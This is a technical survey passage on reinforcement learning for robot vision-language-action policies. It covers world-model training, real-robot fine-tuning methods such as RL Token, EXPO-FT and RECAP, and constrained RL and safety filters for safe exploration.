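WoVR needs new recordings for every new task. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* that these recordings are mostly unnecessary, because a bowl slides the same way whatever the instruction. Their method, RAW-Dream, trains one world model on general robot data and reuses it for new tasks without training it further.

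For the real-robot test, they trained a video generator on a large public collection of robot recordings and then on about four hours of "play", in which an operator grasped, pushed and knocked over objects without a particular task. They used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to judge success. Each new task needed only three demonstrations, which they used for supervised fine-tuning before starting RL.

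RL in this world model raised success on four real tasks from 60 of 120 trials to 86. Successes at putting a spoon in a bowl rose from 11 of 30 trials to 20, while successes at stacking blocks rose only from 12 to 15. The layouts were new to the world model, but the play data may have included similar movements.

The LIBERO experiments tested more distant transfer. Wang and colleagues trained the world model on 90 tasks and used it to practise 40 others, with one demonstration of each. Average success rose from 43.4% to 52.3%. On the ten tasks with unfamiliar objects, where the world model's video was worst, success barely changed, from 46.4% to 47.2%. After they trained the world model further on 500 rollouts from those ten tasks, practice in it raised success on them to 79.8%.

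Adding the same amount of data for each group of tasks raised the overall average to 66.0%. WoVR's world model, trained from scratch on 2,500 rollouts per group, reached 60.9%. A general world model can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed from the new task, though some is still needed.

In unfamiliar scenes, keeping the first frame as a reference sometimes caused the world model to put objects back where they had started, leaving "ghosts" that misled the judge. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding increasing noise to the first frame as the rollout went on.

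RL also needed a general-purpose judge, Qwen3-VL. When a classifier trained on the few available demonstrations replaced it, RL lowered average success to 31.7%, below the rate without RL.

### How prediction errors build up

False predictions add up over a rollout much as a policy's own mistakes do. Suppose each generated step has a 2% chance of being physically false, for example because a cup passes through a finger. If the steps are independent, the chance that a rollout of $H$ steps contains no false step is

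$$(1-0.02)^H$$

This is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and only 2% for 200.

Prediction errors are not independent, because the world model receives its own predicted frames as input. A cup that fades in one frame may be gone a few frames later. When errors cluster like this, more rollouts have no errors than the formula predicts, but the others are worse. Some errors, such as a misplaced shadow, don't affect the task.

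Longer rollouts are less accurate. In WoVR's LIBERO tests, the LPIPS difference between generated and true frames averaged 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512.

### How RL exploits false successes

A single false success in a generated video can corrupt an RL update. Suppose a policy attempts a task eight times and would fail every time on the real robot, but the world model shows one attempt succeeding. Eight failures would normally give GRPO no training signal. Here, the false success gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38, so training reinforces a movement that doesn't work. As with a faulty success detector, the risk is greatest on tasks the policy rarely completes.

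Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this in LIBERO. As training went on, success in the world model kept rising while success in LIBERO itself lagged. The gap narrowed after they updated the world model with rollouts from the improved policy.

In a longer task, the false successes came largely from generating every stage without returning to a real image. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended WoVR to several cameras and trained π0.5 to pack a phone in a box, a four-stage task that takes about 70 seconds. When the world model generated the whole task from the first image, it increasingly overestimated success at the later stages. When it started each stage from a real recorded image, its estimates stayed much closer to reality.

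### Testing the remedies

Restarting from real images keeps generated rollouts short. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, WoVR averaged 82.5% with restarts and 79.7% without them. The phone task gave a more complicated result, with 20 real trials per policy:

| Training | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6 of 20 |
| RL from the first image, reward for the whole task | 10 of 20 |
| RL from the first image, reward for each stage | 11 of 20 |
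| RL with restarts, mostly at early stages | 4 of 20 |
| RL with restarts, equally often at each stage | 15 of 20 |

For the policy that packed only four phones, Zhou and colleagues chose restarts in proportion to how often the policy reached each stage by itself. It therefore got little practice at closing the lid, and closed it in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached that stage. With equal practice at every stage, the policy closed the lid in 15 of 16 such trials. Restarts helped only when they gave the policy enough practice at the end of the task. The difference between 15 and 11 successes could be due to chance, but the improvement over SFT probably isn't.

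Restarts also require real recordings that reach the later stages. For the phone task, people had to mark where each stage began, and each stage needed its own success detector.

Another remedy is to discard rollouts when the world model is uncertain. After each apparent success, RAW-Dream generates the video again from the same actions with different random noise, and drops the rollout if the judge labels the second video a failure. This raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% in the LIBERO test without data from the new tasks.

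This check catches random errors much better than consistent ones. If the world model shows a bad grasp succeeding in 20% of videos, two videos will both show success only 4% of the time. If it makes the same mistake in 95% of videos, the false success passes the check 90% of the time. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a separate network that estimates how unreliable each rollout is, so that GRPO can give doubtful ones less weight. This method also improved results on LIBERO, but the network learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds of error.

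New real data can correct a world model's consistent errors, especially if it comes from the current policy. In the same two groups of LIBERO tasks, WoVR averaged 75.8% when its world model learned from 1,500 rollouts of the original policy. Adding 1,000 more rollouts of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%.

Fresh data does not always prevent a decline, however. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports that the policy got worse in an attempt to reproduce VLAW on a simulated task. The paper proposes checking whether each generated video matches the robot's actions, as well as whether it shows progress, before training on it.

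Exploration can also be made easier for the world model to predict. Adding separate noise to each action in a chunk makes the arm jitter in ways that the recordings rarely show. Zhou and colleagues instead added the same random shift to every action in a chunk. On a simulated bottle task, this raised success from 71% to 92%, while separate noise raised it to 74%.

### World models compared with physics simulators

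Vedder expects conventional simulators to win, but a direct comparison on a real arm mostly favours the world model. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained the same OpenVLA-OFT policy with RL in a world model and in SIMPLER, and tested each version 50 times per task:

| Real task | Before RL | After RL in SIMPLER | After RL in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
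| Close drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

SIMPLER seemed to have an advantage, because its training included digital copies of the test scenes, while the world model's training didn't include these tasks. But the rewards differed. Sharma and colleagues rewarded partial progress in SIMPLER because the policy rarely finished a task there. A newer simulator with more varied scenes might also do better than SIMPLER.

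A world model that already covers a robot and its surroundings needs only a photograph and an instruction to start a new task. If it does not cover them, someone has to record rollouts and label which ones succeeded. A physics simulator needs a model of each object and a program that detects success. Shi and colleagues spent about a day preparing these for four tasks. The two approaches can therefore take similar amounts of work for a single task, but a world model saves much more work once it covers many tasks.

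**Contact accuracy.** A world model can learn from video how a towel folds, without anyone measuring its stiffness. But it outputs images, not forces, so engineers can't use it to check whether the robot squeezes too hard. It can also lose accuracy. In a RoboTwin test, Zhou and colleagues trained π0.5 to adjust a bottle and ring a bell. Its success rates were 92% and 94% after practice in the world model, compared with 95% and 99% after extensive practice in RoboTwin itself. Neither task involves a tight fit, where small errors matter more.

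WoVR+ generates about nine frames per second for three cameras, so 70 seconds of robot time takes about 75 seconds to generate, whereas a physics simulator can run thousands of robots at once. One policy update took 121 minutes when every phone-packing rollout covered the whole task, but 28 minutes with restarts. At that rate, 50 updates would take about a day instead of more than four. Sharma and colleagues used four data-centre GPUs for one to two days, which many laboratories can afford, but a physics simulator would probably provide far more practice for the same money.

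Sharma and colleagues used image-editing software to add distracting objects to starting photographs, then had a policy practise in the world model from the edited images. They also started RL from a photograph of the test scene, which raised the policy's real-world success rate at closing a drawer from 62% to 100% but generally made it worse at other tasks. The world model becomes unreliable if the starting photograph differs too much from its training data. A physics simulator, by contrast, applies the same equations to any object that engineers have modelled, even one that no robot has touched.

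## Learning on the real robot from minutes or hours of experience

SimpleVLA-RL used more than 150,000 attempts in simulation, while recent methods for training on a real arm often use fewer than a thousand. These methods reuse old data, start from a VLA that already succeeds fairly often, and train only a small part of the network. They also keep the robot's actions close to those the VLA proposes, and many let a person take over when an attempt is going wrong.

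### Reusing every attempt

Most methods for real robots are off-policy so that they can reuse rollouts, which are slow to collect because a person resets the scene between attempts. They store every attempt in a replay buffer, along with the demonstrations and any human corrections, and sample from it repeatedly during training.

The critic learns by comparing its estimate at one moment with its estimate a little later. For a chunk of $C$ actions, the target for the estimate is

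$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{C-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^C\, Q'(s_{t+C}, a')$$

Here $a'$ is the chunk that the current policy would choose next, and $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose the robot spends ten steps moving a plug towards a socket and earns no reward, but $Q'$ is 0.8 for the next chunk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.99^{10} \times 0.8 \approx 0.72$. The calculation is the same whether an old policy, the current one or a person moved the plug, so old data stays useful.

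The reward for inserting the plug reaches earlier actions through the critic's value estimates, one estimate at a time. At 50 actions per second, a ten-second insertion has a chain of 500 estimates if the critic scores single actions, but only 50 if it scores chunks of ten.

*VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier systems that made this approach practical. HIL-SERL (2024) trains a small network from scratch with the help of human corrections, and reportedly achieved near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours per task. ConRFT (2025) fine-tunes Octo first on stored data and then on the robot. Its reported success rate averaged 96.3% across eight tasks after 45 to 90 minutes of practice on each.

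### RL Token: correcting a frozen VLA

The part of a task that most needs practice is often short. A VLA may carry an electric screwdriver to the right place and then miss the screw head by a millimetre. Physical Intelligence designed its RL Token method to improve one difficult stage like this in hours or even minutes.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues first fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the task. The VLA's last layer produces a separate set of features for each piece of the images and the instruction, which is too much for a small network to learn from quickly. They therefore train a network to compress these features into one vector, the RL token. A second network learns to reconstruct the features from that vector, so the vector must keep most of their information. They then freeze the VLA and the compressing network.

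During practice, the VLA proposes a chunk $\tilde{a}$, and a small network called the actor outputs the chunk $a$ that the robot carries out. The actor receives the proposal, the RL token and the robot's own position. Training minimises the average of

$$L = -Q(x, a) + \beta\, \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the RL token and the robot's position. The first term favours chunks that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises leaving the VLA's proposal.

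Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.2 for every millimetre that the screwdriver moves further left than the VLA proposed. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of $d$ millimetres gives a loss of $-0.2d + 0.1d^2$, which is lowest at 1 millimetre. With $\beta = 0.02$, the loss is lowest at 5 millimetres. If the critic is wrong and the VLA was right, the stronger penalty limits the robot's error to 1 millimetre instead of 5.

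Early in training, when the critic's estimates are still poor, the actor can keep the loss low by copying the proposal. To prevent this, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues replace the proposal with zeros in a random share of training samples, so the actor also has to learn to produce good action chunks without it.

They tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. The original VLA could already plug in the Ethernet cable, but it often approached the port, backed away and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the connector in with one movement, and if the connector caught, it kept pressing and wiggled it. No demonstration contained the wiggle. Half of the insertions after practice were faster than every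 human demonstration.

Removing the penalty for deviating from the VLA's action chunk hurt performance more than any other change to the design. Two competing methods that chose one action at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task, which is consistent with the longer sequence of decisions they had to learn.

Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or about 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data excluding resets. People had also recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task. During practice, a person decided when the actor should take over from the VLA and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

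### EXPO-FT: choosing among candidate actions

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, also train a small network to correct a VLA, but they give it several proposals to work on and put a hard limit on the corrections. At each decision, π0.5 generates eight chunks $a_i$ from different random noise, and the small network adds an edit $e_i$ to each. The critic scores all 16 chunks, edited and unedited, and the robot carries out four or eight steps of the one with the highest score:

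$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a_i,\; a_i + e_i\}} Q(s, a), \qquad |e_i| \le b$$

The bound $b$ applies to every number in the edit and ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 in the units of the robot's commands. Most of the tasks that need precision use the smallest value.

Picking the highest score favours chunks that the critic overrates. If all 16 chunks were equally good and the critic's errors were random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen chunk would be overrated by about 0.18 on average. To counter this, Dong and colleagues train ten critics and use the lower of two randomly chosen estimates when they calculate training targets. The bound also helps by keeping the candidates close to actions that the data covers.

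EXPO-FT also continues to train the VLA by imitation on the replay buffer. As the critic selects better action chunks, the buffer fills with better actions for the VLA to copy. When the VLA was frozen, the policy did not reach 30 successes in 30 trials within the same practice time.

The full method scored 30 out of 30 on all eight tasks. The table compares it with SFT and with HG-DAgger, which trains the VLA to imitate an operator's corrections and does not use rewards.

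| Task | Demonstrations | Minutes of practice | SFT | HG-DAgger | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg | 25 | 18 | 16/30 | 18/30 | 30/30 |
| Hang first light bulb | 40 | 18 | 23/30 | 18/30 | 30/30 |
| Hang second light bulb | 30 | 35 | 21/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Plug in the lights | 25 | 16 | 23/30 | 24/30 | 30/30 |
| Scoop candy | 20 | 20 | 22/30 | 28/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a cube | 10 | 14 | 22/30 | 26/30 | 30/30 |
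| Put a flower in a bottle | 25 | 14 | 14/30 | 24/30 | 30/30 |
| Pocket a pool ball | 30 | 18 | 23/30 | 14/30 | 30/30 |

Thirty successes in a row on one task are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, but 240 successes across eight quite different tasks are strong evidence that the method works.

The average of 19.1 minutes covers only the time the robot spent attempting the tasks. Before that, people recorded the demonstrations, fine-tuned the VLA until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time, and wrote a program to detect success on each task. Somebody reset the scene after every attempt on three of the tasks, and stepped in only when needed on two others, for example when the egg fell out of the pan or too much candy spilled. An operator also watched the robot and corrected it, often at first and hardly ever by the end. With this work included, a full working day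 per task is probably a more realistic estimate.

When Dong and colleagues repeated the egg and cube tasks without the operator's corrections, the policies still scored 30 out of 30 but needed much more practice. This may explain why EXPO-FT did so badly in Su, Yang and colleagues' cable test, where it had no corrections and only 29 minutes of practice.

### Learning from an operator's corrections

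Copying corrections does not reliably improve a policy. HG-DAgger averaged 22.1 successes in 30 trials, barely more than the 20.5 for SFT, and it made the robot much worse at pool. An operator probably can't do much to improve a fast stroke once it has begun. RL can also use the attempts in which nobody intervened, and the critic can learn which corrections led to success.

How corrections are stored can still limit what RL learns from them. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in RL Token. When an operator takes over, RL Token stores the operator's action in place of the VLA's proposal. Suppose the VLA proposes moving a charger 4 millimetres too far left, and the operator moves it to the right place. The stored sample contains the operator's correct action as both the proposal and the action taken. The bad proposal is missing from the sample, although the actor will have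 to correct similar ones when it works without an operator.

BEE stores both the proposal and the correction. It trains a separate network to predict how an operator would correct each proposal, and how much operators' corrections vary in each dimension of the action. The policy then has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted corrected value of the $i$-th of $D$ numbers in the chunk and $\sigma_i$ is its predicted spread. (Training enforces this limit through an adjustable penalty, so the policy can sometimes exceed it.) If operators always lift a charger to the same height within about 1 millimetre, a 3-millimetre departure in height contributes 9 to the sum. If their sideways movements vary by about 5 millimetres, the same departure sideways contributes only 0.36. The policy therefore stays close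 to the operators where they are consistent and has more freedom to find something better where they aren't.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RL Token using the same amount of practice data:

| Task | VLA before RL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
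| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

On the charger task, RL Token at first made a good policy considerably worse, and it needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%. A team that stopped practice after a fixed number of minutes could end up with a worse policy than it started with. Zhao and colleagues ran RL Token themselves and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would have, but the early drop is a real risk because a new actor begins with an untrained critic.

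### Moving objects and tight fits

A VLA's actions are always based on a slightly old image, because the network takes time to run. This matters little when a cube is lying still, but a block on a turntable may have moved several centimetres. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) adapts EXPO-FT to this problem. The VLA computes its next chunks while the robot carries out the current one. When they are ready, the small network edits them using the newest image, and the critic chooses among them.

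They tested this on picking a block off a turntable, taking an object from another moving arm, balancing a ball on a plate, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. On the last three tasks, they added a delay to imitate slower hardware, so the VLA's image was about 167 milliseconds old, or five steps at 30 steps per second. With at most ten minutes of practice per task and no human corrections, average success rose from 42% to 97%.

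Better timing explains some of that rise. A policy trained only by imitation that could compute its next chunk while moving succeeded 60% of the time. Ordinary EXPO-FT with the same ability reached 83%, and editing with the newest image raised this to 97%.

Su, Shen and colleagues tested VLA-Precision on nine chemistry tasks, including one that requires placing small vials in a rack with a tolerance of 0.35 millimetres. After an average of 45.8 minutes of practice per task, the robot succeeded in 98.3% of trials, compared with 67.8% for π0.5 trained only on demonstrations. The gain did not come from extra demonstrations, because the RL policies used 60 to 120 per task while the π0.5 policies used 120 to 200. The largest improvement was on brushing out a test tube with two arms, where success rose from 10% to 95%.

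VLA-Precision trains only a small set of added weights in the action expert. The vision-language model stays fixed, so the training program can compute its output for each stored image once and reuse it in later updates. This and other savings made training up to 10.9 times faster, so the robot can use each update sooner.

On the same nine tasks, the older methods HIL-SERL and ConRFT averaged only 2.8% and 7.8%, although both had reported near-perfect results on their own tasks. One likely reason is that objects in most of the chemistry tasks could start anywhere in an area up to 40 centimetres across. Dong and colleagues also saw HIL-SERL struggle in a task where a cube could be anywhere on the work surface. It never succeeded after the standard amount of practice, but succeeded in 27 of 30 trials after more. A training time in minutes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range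 of starting positions.

The positions varied much less in *GRAFT* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where objects moved by at most 3 centimetres in each direction. With 10 demonstrations and 45 minutes of practice for each of four laboratory tasks, the robot succeeded without help in 33 of its last 40 practice attempts. During training, GRAFT uses masks of the small regions that matter, such as the rim of a tube, to teach the policy where to look. A version without these masks succeeded in 20 of its last 40 attempts. Both results come from the end of practice, while the policy was still changing, and not from a separate test.

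### RECAP: retraining between rounds of practice

Correcting one short stage helps less with a task such as folding a shirt, which can go wrong at almost any point. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for longer tasks. The robot practises for a while, and engineers then retrain the whole VLA on everything collected so far. They can repeat this for several rounds, though one round often improves performance a lot.

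People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A separate network learns to predict the future reward $V(o_t)$ from the camera images and the instruction. In an attempt that is going to succeed, this is simply minus the number of steps left. RECAP then calculates the advantage of the actions over the next $N$ steps:

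$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs another 400 steps to finish a shirt. After 50 steps, it predicts 320 more. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles a sleeve and the prediction after 50 steps is 380, the advantage is −30.

RECAP turns each advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for the task. It labels human corrections positive whatever the network predicts. The VLA receives the label as part of its input and learns to imitate all the data, good and bad. When the VLA runs on the robot, engineers always give it the positive label.

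For example, suppose that in a certain situation the robot grabbed a shirt by the sleeve 70% of the time and by the shoulder 30% of the time. Of these actions, 20% of the sleeve grasps and 80% of the shoulder grasps earned a positive label. Among the positive examples, the shoulder grasp's share is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

A policy that imitates the data accurately will therefore choose the shoulder 63% of the time when it receives the positive label, up from 30%. The method needs only ordinary imitation training, so it avoids the problem of calculating a flow-matching policy's action probabilities. It also lets the VLA learn from failures, which many simpler methods mostly discard.

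RECAP can strengthen the effect by also training the VLA without the label and then exaggerating the difference between the two:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid I, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)} \right)^{\beta}$$

Here $I$ is the positive label. With $\beta = 1$, the shoulder grasp stays at 63%, while $\beta = 2$ raises it to 87%. Amin and colleagues mostly kept $\beta$ at 1, because high values can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

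The RECAP evaluation used throughput, the number of successes per hour, because it captures both speed and reliability. A robot that succeeds in 80% of 100-second attempts completes about 29 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds in 90% of 60-second attempts completes 54. RECAP more than doubled throughput on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate on these tasks by at least half. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

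RECAP took much more practice than the other methods. Su, Shen and colleagues count over 1,000 attempts per task on average. At 200 seconds each, the time limit for making an espresso, 1,000 attempts would take about 56 hours.

Several robots can share that work. SOP, a system from 2026, trains one shared policy on experience from a fleet of robots. Four robots could in principle complete 56 hours of attempts in 14 hours. Su, Shen and colleagues point out that a larger fleet collects data faster but does not reduce the computation needed for each update of a large VLA. More robots also mean more resets, so the human work per attempt does not fall unless the resets are automatic.

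### Does practice turn a generalist into a specialist?

Choi and colleagues object that fine-tuning on a real robot often turns a broadly trained VLA into an "overfitted, scene-specific policy", because varying real scenes is so expensive. The policy might do the practised task well in only one place, and might also forget other tasks.

Their own simulations suggest that practising in one place is less harmful than this implies. After RL in a single scene, their policy succeeded in 53% of attempts in new scenes, compared with about 10% before RL. However, the simulator varied the lighting, the camera position and the positions of the robot and objects within that scene. A real laboratory bench varies less, so practice there might carry over less well.

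Those simulations covered only picking up and placing objects, so they did not measure whether the policy forgot other tasks. Its original training data also included sweeping, opening drawers and folding towels, and RL could have erased any of these skills.

Freezing the VLA during RL lets engineers recover it by switching off the small network, but it may have lost much of its generality before RL begins. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of one task before they freeze it, and Su, Shen and colleagues retrain all of its weights in this way. Imitating such a narrow set of demonstrations may do more harm than the RL that follows. In Li and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, further SFT often reduced success on other tasks to zero, while RL improved it.

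Separate correctors also become harder to manage as the number of tasks grows. A robot with 50 difficult skills would need 50 small networks and a way to decide when to use each.

One alternative is distillation, in which the VLA learns to imitate the improved behaviour. Probe, Learn, Distill (PLD), a method from 2025, trains a residual policy on top of a frozen VLA, records the resulting behaviour, and then uses the recordings for SFT. One VLA can learn the improvements for many tasks from a mixture of their recordings. The mixture also discourages forgetting, because a VLA that got worse at one task would make larger errors on that task's recordings.

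The best evidence that this works at scale comes from Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which matched the company's RL-trained specialists after learning partly from the specialists' recorded experience. It extends RECAP's labels by marking each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. Engineers can then ask the model for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. Unlike a narrow specialist, π0.7 could also fold a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first try with that robot.

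But Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on a very large dataset from many robots, along with human demonstrations and videos of people, and few laboratories could repeat that training after every new skill. The results also don't show whether a few rounds of distillation would preserve a smaller model's skills. Dong and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of their eight tasks and tested it only on that task, so it is unclear whether the robot could still pick up a cube after learning to play pool, a task on which it never missed.

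## Keeping exploration within safe limits

Rewarding only success did not make VLAs gentler in Fan and colleagues' tests, so engineers need other ways to keep practice safe. They can add safety to the training objective, or add a layer that alters the policy's dangerous commands before they reach the motors. A person can also watch the robot and take over.

### Constrained RL

In constrained RL, the robot receives a cost $c_t$ at each step as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 if the arm hits something and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return $J(\theta)$ among those whose average cost per rollout stays within a limit $d$:

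$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

The usual method turns this back into ordinary RL by charging the policy for each unit of cost. The policy maximises $J(\theta) - \lambda J_c(\theta)$, where the price $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that changes after every round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\theta) - d)\right)$$

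Suppose the limit is 2 collisions per rollout, the policy averages 12, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.035. Each round adds 0.35 to the multiplier, so after three rounds the penalty for a collision is slightly larger than the reward for a success. If the average later falls to 1, the multiplier shrinks by 0.035 per round, which lets the policy take more risks again. If taking risks helps the robot succeed, training therefore tends to settle near the limit rather than at zero collisions.

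Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used this method to train SPOC, a VLA that drives a simulated mobile robot with an arm around people's homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The simulator drew on 150,000 generated homes and 800,000 object models. It charged a cost of 1 for each of five kinds of unsafe event:

- colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner
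- hitting something that the robot had seen earlier but that was no longer in view
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on a table edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline FLaRe, which fine-tunes a VLA with RL for task success alone. They set the cost limit for each task at 20% of FLaRe's average cost.

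| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly. Subtracting a fixed penalty from FLaRe's reward worked much less well, with 45% success and a cost of 18.2 on the combined task.

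Stricter safety limits reduced success only slightly in these tasks, probably because hitting furniture seldom helps a robot find an object. When Zhang and colleagues halved the limit on the first task, the safety cost fell to 1.16 and the success rate fell only to 82.2%, the same as FLaRe's. Training in dangerous scenes mattered more. A policy trained in single rooms without the deliberate hazards had a safety cost of 5.01 on that task and succeeded only 64.5% of the time.

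The evidence from real robots is limited. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported no real-world tests and said that physical barriers or filters would still be necessary. For a later version, they ran the pick-up policy on a two-armed robot with multi-fingered hands, with tracking software supplying object positions. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They published videos but no count of trials or collisions, so the test shows that the behaviour can transfer but not how reliably it does so.

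### What a limit on average cost does not promise

On the combined task, the limit was 20% of FLaRe's unsafe events, or about 8.7 per attempt, so a policy that averaged 8.1 was within it. The limit also holds only in conditions like those in training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the simulated homes, the average on this task rose to 15.3 unsafe events per attempt.

A limit on average cost can also allow rare, severe accidents. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per rollout, brushing against the table has a cost of 1, and crushing someone's hand has a cost of 10. A robot stays within the limit whether it brushes against the table once every ten rollouts or crushes a hand once every 100. With costs of only 0 or 1, as in SafeVLA, it could crush a hand every tenth rollout and still comply. Zhang and colleagues chose these costs for clarity and suggest weighting them by severity in future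 work.

SafeVLA's training did reduce the worst cases, although its constraint didn't require this. Its most dangerous test attempt had a safety cost of about 10, compared with 358 for FLaRe. Checking for rare accidents takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an accident happens less than once in 1,000 rollouts, engineers need about 3,000 rollouts without one, which is several times as many as most real-robot methods use for training.

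The policy also exceeds the limit early in training. In SafeVLA, the average cost usually fell below the limit after about a million of the 15 million training steps. A real robot taking 10 steps per second would need about 28 hours to reach that point, whereas EXPO-FT's real-world practice took an average of 19 minutes per task. This kind of constrained RL is therefore much better suited to simulators.

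A policy can also violate safety limits inside a learned world model without causing damage. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained RL in which a video world model predicts how unsafe a VLA's actions would be. However, the policy can only learn to avoid accidents that the world model predicts.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that charging for average cost tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its alternative is to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation at all. In the standard form of this idea, called reachability, the value of a state is

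$$V(s) = \max_\pi \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative after a violation. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A gripper 2 centimetres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet. But if it is moving at 0.3 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 4.5 centimetres to stop, so $V$ is already negative.

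ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate this value from images, using safety scores from a vision-language model. The policy learns to maximise reward where the estimate is comfortably safe and to recover where it isn't. Across five benchmarks, safety cost was 57% lower on average than with SafeVLA, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. The estimate can be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee safety during exploration.

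### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out, so it can protect the robot from the first minute of practice. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter requires

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is how fast $h$ is changing. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than twice the distance per second. That is 0.2 metres per second at 10 centimetres and 0.04 at 2 centimetres. A gripper that starts 10 centimetres away and always moves as fast as the filter allows is at $10e^{-2t}$ centimetres after $t$ seconds. It gets to 1.4 centimetres after one second and 0.2 after two, but never touches the obstacle.

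The filter changes the VLA's action $u_{\text{VLA}}$ as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose the gripper is 2 centimetres from a vase and the VLA commands it to move towards the vase at 0.15 metres per second and sideways at 0.10. The filter cuts the speed towards the vase to 0.04 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper moves past the vase. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that these filters are fast to compute. Researchers have adapted them to rules that depend on what an object is as well as where it is.

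*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a filter called AEGIS to π0.5. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds the object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of 3D points. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid around these points, represents the gripper as another ellipsoid, and uses the distance between the two ellipsoids as $h$. The correction itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

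The test was SafeLIBERO, a set of LIBERO tasks with obstacles placed near the target or in the robot's path. Across 1,600 simulated attempts, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The task success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target.

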